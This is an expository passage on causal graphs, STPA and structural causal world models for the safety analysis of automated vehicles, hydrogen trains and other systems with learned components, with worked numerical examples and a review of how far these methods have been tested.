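Unrolling has drawbacks. Engineers can reuse the same probabilities in every period only if the mechanisms stay the same, and here retraining changes the detector. The time step also has to be shorter than the fastest reaction, or two drivers who respond to each other within one step will form a loop again. But some feedback is slow. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* (2026) gives structural fatigue as an example of a change in a machine's surroundings that can undermine guarantees about its control.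 A year of driving for an hour a day would take about 13 million steps of a tenth of a second, so engineers would probably need separate graphs for fast and slow effects.

### Mechanisms that change together

An intervention in a causal graph replaces one mechanism and assumes that the others stay the same. This assumption can fail when people adapt. Suppose a detector misses 5.6% of pedestrians and the driver brakes in half of those cases, so nobody brakes for 2.8%. The developers halve the misses and predict that this figure will fall to 1.4%. But people are poor at monitoring automation that rarely fails, as the investigators of the Tempe crash noted. If drivers now brake for only a fifth of the missed pedestrians, nobody brakes for 2.24% of all pedestrians, a reduction of a fifth instead of a half.

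Adding an arrow from the detector's reliability to the driver's attention would correct the graph. To estimate the size of this effect, engineers would have to observe drivers who are used to the better system, because a short trial with new drivers would probably underestimate it.

Mechanisms inside a single network can also depend on each other. In the Siemens study, training on varying loads increased both correct detections and false alarms. An engineer could draw separate nodes for missed arcs and false alarms and change one node's table while holding the other's fixed, but there may be no way to train the network that changes one error rate without changing the other.

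### Probabilities without enough data

Suppose a detector's miss rate depends on three kinds of weather, three levels of light, ten types of object, four distances and three degrees of occlusion. The table for that node has 1,080 rows. Showing with 95% confidence that the miss rate for one row is below 1% takes about 300 objects without a miss, so the whole table would need about 324,000 objects, including 300 for each of the rarest combinations. Gansch and colleagues keep their tables small by sorting continuous quantities into a few classes. This reduces the data needed, but the table can't show differences within a class, such as between objects at 60 and 200 metres if both count as "far".

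When engineers lack data, they rely on judgement. *Unsafe at any AUC* (Kroll, Smart and colleagues, 2026) describes how organisations multiply the low failure probabilities of individual components and then ignore the tiny probability that results. Some of the component probabilities are manufacturers' assertions, which hold only if someone maintains the component properly.

A safety recommendation drawn from a causal graph can depend heavily on an assumed number. In *The Necessity of a Holistic Safety Evaluation Framework for AI-Based Automation Features*, Abbaspour, Mahadevan and colleagues (2026), engineers at Qualcomm, consider a car that lets drivers take their hands off the wheel on suitable roads. If its perception software wrongly classifies a road as suitable, the function may switch on when the driver still needs to steer. The engineers use a cause tree, which is related to a fault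 tree, to trace this hazard to a possible weakness in what the software learned. They then assume that the remaining risk exceeds the acceptance criterion and conclude that the car needs several different ways of checking where it is. The tree helps locate the problem, but the need for these checks depends on the assumption about risk.

### Causes outside the machine

Kroll and colleagues mainly argue that disasters have organisational causes which engineers repeatedly overlook. A rubber seal that failed in the cold destroyed the space shuttle Challenger in 1986. Some people at NASA and its contractors knew of the risk, but the organisations had gradually come to tolerate it, which the sociologist Diane Vaughan called the "normalization of deviance". Boeing argued to regulators that a new subsystem of the 737 MAX had already been proven in a military tanker, but the MAX version differed in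 important ways that pilots did not know about, and fatal accidents followed. A graph of sensors, software and control surfaces could represent how the aircraft crashed, but not the organisational reasons why nobody had prevented it.

In one example, the learned component may have made no error. A model that allocated extra care to high-risk patients used the cost of treatment as a measure of how ill people were. In the United States, Black patients spend less on healthcare than other patients with equivalent conditions. Suppose two patients are equally ill, but treatment costs $10,000 a year for one and $6,000 for the other. A model that predicts both costs perfectly will still give the second patient a lower priority. The developers had worried about bias but had not recognised it in their choice of target.

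A collection of disasters, like a single accident, shows that a path to harm exists but not how often organisations follow it. Kroll and colleagues write that the preconditions for disaster, such as constant rush and a reluctance to report bad news, are widespread in information technology. If so, many companies have these habits without having a disaster, and estimating how much the habits raise the risk would require studying those companies too.

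A causal graph can include organisational causes, such as Uber's practices, which were a common cause of several failures in Tempe. The number of operators is as clearly defined a variable as the presence of fog. A company's culture is harder to include, because do(culture = good) does not specify what anyone should change. Engineers can replace culture with specific measures, such as giving a senior safety manager the power to stop a release, but they will have few comparable cases from which to estimate the effect.

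### Leveson's objection and her method

Nancy Leveson, a safety researcher at MIT, objects to explaining accidents as chains of events. *Structural causal modeling and STPA for the risk analysis of a rail system* (Riccardi, Compare and colleagues, 2025) summarises her alternative, in which safety is a property of the whole system that emerges from how its parts interact. Regulators constrain companies, managers constrain engineers, and software constrains machines, and each level needs feedback from the one below. Accidents happen when this control is inadequate, whether or not any part has failed.

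Suppose a car's detector is required to find pedestrians at 40 metres, and its brakes are required to stop the car within 45 metres. The car can still hit someone when both parts meet these requirements, so a list of component failures would not include this accident.

Leveson's hazard analysis, System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), has four steps. For a car with automatic emergency braking, they might go as follows:

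1. Analysts define the losses to prevent, such as injury to a pedestrian, and the hazards that could lead to them, such as a car closing on a person at undiminished speed. They turn each hazard into a constraint: the car must slow down in time.
2. They draw the control structure. The driver and the braking software are controllers, braking is a control action, the car's motion is the process they control, and the camera and radar provide feedback.
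3. They look for unsafe control actions, of which STPA recognises four types.
4. They ask why a controller might give an unsafe command, and why the car might fail to carry out a safe one.

| Type of unsafe control action | Example |
|---|---|
| The controller does not act | The software does not brake for a pedestrian |
| The controller acts when it should not | The software brakes for a traffic cone with a lorry close behind |
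| It acts too early, too late or in the wrong order | The software starts braking half a second before impact |
| It acts for too long or stops too soon | The software releases the brakes when the detector briefly loses the pedestrian |

In the fourth step of STPA, analysts may find a cause in the detector, but also in a driver who expected the car to brake or a manager who approved a delay to avoid false alarms. According to Abbaspour and colleagues, STPA is widely used in the aerospace and car industries.

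Riccardi and colleagues report comparisons in which STPA found every accident scenario that traditional methods had found, as well as others. They cite the same reference for this claim as for the method itself, so it is not independent evidence. A longer list of scenarios is useful only if engineers can tell which ones matter, and STPA is weak at this. It takes a long time on large systems, depends heavily on the analyst's judgement, and produces no probabilities for setting priorities. Leveson's school accepts the lack of probabilities because it holds that understanding the whole system does more to prevent accidents than calculating the chances of a sequence of events.

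The objection is stronger against fault trees than against causal graphs, because a graph need not be a chain and its nodes need not be failures. In the example of the detector and the brakes, detection distance and stopping distance can both have arrows to the crash, which occurs whenever the detection distance is shorter than the stopping distance. In the example of the partly blocked lane, BMW's engineers used a causal network to find a danger of this kind. But whoever draws a graph still has to find the right nodes, and STPA is a systematic way of looking for them.

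### A hydrogen railway

Riccardi and colleagues combine the two methods for the Brescia-Iseo-Edolo line in northern Italy, where a project is introducing hydrogen trains. Because hydrogen is new to the railway, there is little operating experience from which to estimate probabilities, and experts used to diesel may overlook hydrogen's particular dangers.

One approach uses System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA) to find hazards and the unsafe control actions behind them. Each hazard, such as an uncontrolled release of high-pressure gas, then becomes the first event in a structural causal model, a causal graph whose mechanisms are equations or probabilistic rules. The model represents how the hazard could lead to losses of different severity, depending on the circumstances. This fills a gap in STPA, which maps hazards to losses only roughly, under worst-case conditions.

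The paper introduces the method with a simpler safety system. After an anomaly, an operator carries out an emergency procedure, which activates a device, which starts two redundant systems that lower the temperature. The time available is a common cause of whether the operator completes the procedure and how well the device works. Operators with more time complete the procedure more often, but by then the abnormal conditions have put more strain on the device. Comparing cases with and without a completed procedure would therefore make the procedure look less effective than it is. Poor operating conditions would make it look more effective than it is, because they hinder both the operator and the device. An analyst has to adjust for both time and operating conditions, and searching for such variables can reveal conditions that the STPA missed.

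The combination addresses only part of Leveson's objection. The causal model covers only what happens after the hazard occurs, so the management decisions and feedback that led to it are still analysed only qualitatively. Riccardi and colleagues also acknowledge that comparing STPA with older methods would not show how to verify the benefit of their own approach.

*AV-SLAF*, a framework for automated vehicles, works in the other direction, tracing hazards back into the software. It combines STPA with cause trees and adds detailed driving scenarios to the control structure. Applied to automated port vehicles, it produced 84 pairs of a performance limitation and a triggering condition, and a partial cause tree for the planning and control software. Such pairs could supply nodes for a causal graph, but not their probabilities.

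### Structural Causal World Models

Zou and colleagues propose a more ambitious combination, the Structural Causal World Model, which explicitly describes the conditions under which a system can operate safely, including its surroundings, context and internal state. It combines logical constraints, probabilities and causal dependencies in a form that people can read and computers can check. Despite its name, it is not a neural network that predicts what will happen next.

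For example, suppose a car travelling at 50 km/h starts braking half a second after it detects a pedestrian. It needs about 21 metres to stop on a dry road and 31 on a wet one. Its detector finds pedestrians at 40 metres in dry weather and at 22 in heavy rain. The logical constraint is that the car must detect people before it is too late to stop. Heavy rain violates this constraint, because the car needs 31 metres to stop and has only 22. An engineer who considered only the slippery road would compare 31 metres with 40 and wrongly find the car safe, as would one who considered only the detector and compared 21 with 22. With a model that includes both effects of rain, the engineer could derive a requirement to slow to about 41 km/h in heavy rain.

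Zou and colleagues intend their models for tracing hazards to their causes, passing requirements down from the system to its parts, and tightening safety constraints as conditions change. They also see the models as a basis for verifying probabilistic guarantees and monitoring a system in operation. They demonstrate hazard analysis and the derivation of safety requirements on examples from automated driving. They describe the method as suitable for any domain, but examples from driving alone cannot establish that.

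Safety researchers had already used causal models that support interventions. Gansch and colleagues calculated the effects of several interventions in their two-sensor network, though with invented data. Some of Zou's group are also cautious about how much new methods can achieve. In *Effective and reflective assurance for AI-based autonomy*, Burton, Zou and Shahbeigi Roudposhti (2025) suggest only that combining several extensions to conventional safety assurance may partly close the gaps in assurance for autonomous AI systems.

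### Systems trained end to end

A detector's output makes a good node because engineers can record and overwrite it. A driving system trained end to end, from camera images to steering and braking, has no such output.

Engineers can still draw a coarser graph. In the earlier example with dim and bright roads, the car failed to brake in 10.8% of dim encounters and 3.0% of bright ones. With only the arrow L → B and these two figures, an engineer can correctly predict that lighting every road would reduce failures to brake from 3.7% to 3.0%. But the engineer can no longer calculate the benefit of better tracking, or tell whether the car missed the pedestrian or detected her and planned badly. Having the network display a list of detected objects helps only if the braking depends on that list. If deleting a pedestrian from the list leaves the braking unchanged, the list is a side effect of the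 network's processing and does not cause the car to brake.

Some newer systems contain a learned world model, a network that predicts how a scene will develop after each possible action. *A Definition and Roadmap for World Models* presents world models as more transparent than end-to-end systems because they represent the environment explicitly, but this is doubtful for models that compress the scene into numbers without assigned meanings. Zeng, Dong and Shao (2026), in *A Latent-Centric Perspective on World Models for Autonomous Driving*, list "limited causal interpretability" among the recurring problems in this research.

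A model can also predict what follows an action without capturing the action's effect. Ma and colleagues note that recordings contain outcomes only for the actions drivers chose. Suppose drivers accelerate across a junction mainly after an oncoming driver has waved them through. A model that does not detect the wave will learn that accelerating is safe, and a car relying on that model could pull out in front of a driver who does not intend to yield.

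Zheng, Ruchkin and colleagues (2026), in *Assuring Learning-Enabled Cyber-Physical Systems with Foundation Models*, propose that learned perception should produce an explicit description of objects, positions and relations, because safety requirements concern these and not pixels. This would restore the missing nodes. The description would include how uncertain each item is and mark some items as unknown. A monitor could hand control to a simpler, verified controller if something went wrong. They present this as a research agenda and concede that perception errors carry over into the description. They also concede that its concepts may not cover everything in an open environment, so the rider on the horse would be a problem here too.

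*Neuro-Symbolic World Models for Counter-factual Safety in Automated Driving* takes a smaller step by adding named risk variables to a learned world model. Its benchmark, built in the driving simulator MetaDrive, records the short-term outcome of each manoeuvre the car could have chosen. A simulator can supply outcomes for manoeuvres the car did not make, which road recordings lack.

### Tests on real systems

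Very little of this work has reached a system in use.

| Work | What the researchers applied it to | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Burton | Abstract formulas and a pedestrian detector as an example | A framework for safety arguments |
| Gansch and colleagues | A two-sensor system with invented probabilities | Measures of each condition's causal effect |
| Riccardi and colleagues | The introduction of hydrogen trains | An analysis of hazards and losses |
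| *AV-SLAF* | Automated port vehicles | 84 pairs and a partial cause tree |
| Zou and colleagues | Driving examples | Hazard analysis and safety requirements |
| Heyn and colleagues | A physical test bench with electric arcs | Fewer missed arcs, more false alarms |

Only Heyn and colleagues trained and tested a learned component on physical measurements, and it was a prototype. Their graph showed the engineers which data to collect, but it did not predict how many more arcs the network would detect. They also did not compare their method with gathering more varied data without a graph, so the improvement may have come more from the data than from the causal reasoning. They expect large systems to need several smaller graphs and software to maintain them.

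The best quantitative test in driving was run in simulation. Jha and colleagues injected the faults that their causal graph had identified as critical, and 82% caused hazards, but the graph had also been trained on simulated drives. Yu finds in a review that researchers still need measurements that connect the behaviour of learned world models with safety in operation.

Gansch and colleagues say their next step is validation on real data, possibly with simulated data as an intermediate stage. For a demanding test, a carmaker could use its graph to forecast how much a planned update would reduce missed pedestrians in each kind of weather, record the forecast before the release, and then compare it with the reduction measured in the fleet.
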